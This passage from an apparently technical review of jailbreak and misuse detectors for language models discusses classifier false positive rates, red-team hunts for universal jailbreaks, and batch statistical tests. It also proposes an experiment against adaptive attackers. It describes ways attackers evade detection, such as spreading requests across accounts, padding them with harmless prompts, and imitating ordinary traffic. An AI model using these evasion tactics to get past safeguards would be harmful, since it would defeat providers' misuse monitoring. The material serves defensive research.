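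#### Results and a caveat

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on live traffic without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05% of traffic, against 0.38% for the earlier generation of classifiers. These rates include any correct flags of real misuse, but since almost all traffic is harmless, the final system's false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%. The two figures come from different deployments, so a difference in traffic may explain part of the improvement.

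Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single method that gets the model to answer all eight test questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model. However, participants in the same programme had also failed to find one for the intermediate two-stage version, and outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The failure of human testers to find a universal jailbreak therefore doesn't rule out that a skilled group with such tools could find one.

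The system shows that a flag rate of 0.05% is possible without a background model. A background model might still help, but Cunningham and colleagues had no reason to test one. We also can't compare the system's robustness with that of MTK or RTV, because its attackers worked by sending queries, while the attackers of MTK and RTV had direct access to the detector.

### Testing prompts in batches

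Some attacks score only slightly above ordinary prompts, so no threshold with a low false positive rate catches them individually. A provider can instead use a two-sample test, which checks whether a batch of prompts and an attack-free reference sample could have come from the same source. The simplest version compares average scores, and others compare the whole distribution of scores or activations.

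In the worked example, the normalised detector's benign scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. If a disguise leaves each attack only 1 point above the benign average, the detector catches 5% of these attacks at 1% FPR. If an account sends 20 of them, their average score is 3.2 standard errors above the benign average. A test on that average catches the account 80% of the time, with a 1% chance of flagging an ordinary account.

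Batching works only if it groups the attacks together. If 10 of the 20 prompts are harmless, the chance of catching the account falls to 23%. If misuse makes up one prompt in 10,000 and the provider tests all traffic as one batch, the batch needs about a billion prompts for the expected shift to reach the 1% threshold. An attacker can exploit this by spreading requests over many accounts or padding each account with ordinary questions.

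The test also detects differences from the reference that have nothing to do with harm. Suppose a toxicologist's harmless prompts score half a point above average because the background model handles toxicology badly. With 20 prompts, the test flags the toxicologist 23% of the time, as often as the account in which half the prompts were attacks. Averaging reduces random noise but not consistent errors in the background model, so those errors become more likely to trigger a flag. A batch test therefore needs a better background model than a test of single prompts, or a separate reference sample for each specialism.

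The reference sample must also stay free of attacks, so a provider that refreshes it from recent traffic would have the contamination problem described earlier.

### The missing comparison

The studies above change too many things at once to isolate the effect of normalising. Besides its use of benign neighbours, MTK differs from HSF in its inputs, its training examples and how easily an attacker can optimise against it. A cleaner test would fix one detector score s and one background estimate b, and change only the rule that combines them.

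The researchers would compare the raw score, the full subtraction s − b, a partial subtraction, and a rule that flags a prompt if either the raw or the normalised score is high. They would set each threshold on real benign traffic to the same FPR, ideally both 1% and 0.1%, and check it on separate traffic. They would use the same harmful requests and search budget for every rule.

They would then need three attackers: one that knows nothing about the detector, one that knows s but not b, and one that knows both. The second and third should include a gradient-free search, since a rule might otherwise look robust only because it is hard to optimise against. They should also run every attack against every rule, including rules it was not designed for, because the unadapted attacks were often more successful in the Gemini results.

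The main result should be the share of requests that both escape detection and get a useful answer, counted for each prompt. Multiplying the two separate rates, as the MTK study did, could give the wrong figure. The researchers should also record how much each attack changed s and b, because the same fall in detection can have different causes.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Normalised score catches more against every attacker | The benefit survives adaptation |
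| Normalised score loses its lead, and b rises on attacks | Attackers are imitating ordinary traffic |
| Normalised score loses its lead, and s falls while b stays the same | Attackers are hiding the signs of misuse, which would also hurt the raw detector |
| Attacks fail with gradients but succeed without them | The rule is hard to optimise against, not robust |

A test with 100 attacks, like the one on RTV, would be enough to distinguish a TPR of 69% from one of 5%. An 80% chance of distinguishing 14% from 10% would take about 1,000 attacks under each rule, or somewhat fewer if the rules were compared on the same prompts.

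JailDAM-RCS, described earlier, would be a convenient starting point because researchers could attack its harmful autoencoder alone, its benign autoencoder alone and the difference between them without building a new detector. Its FPR of 24% in the published test is too high for a real service, so they would first need to check whether it detects anything at an FPR of 1%.
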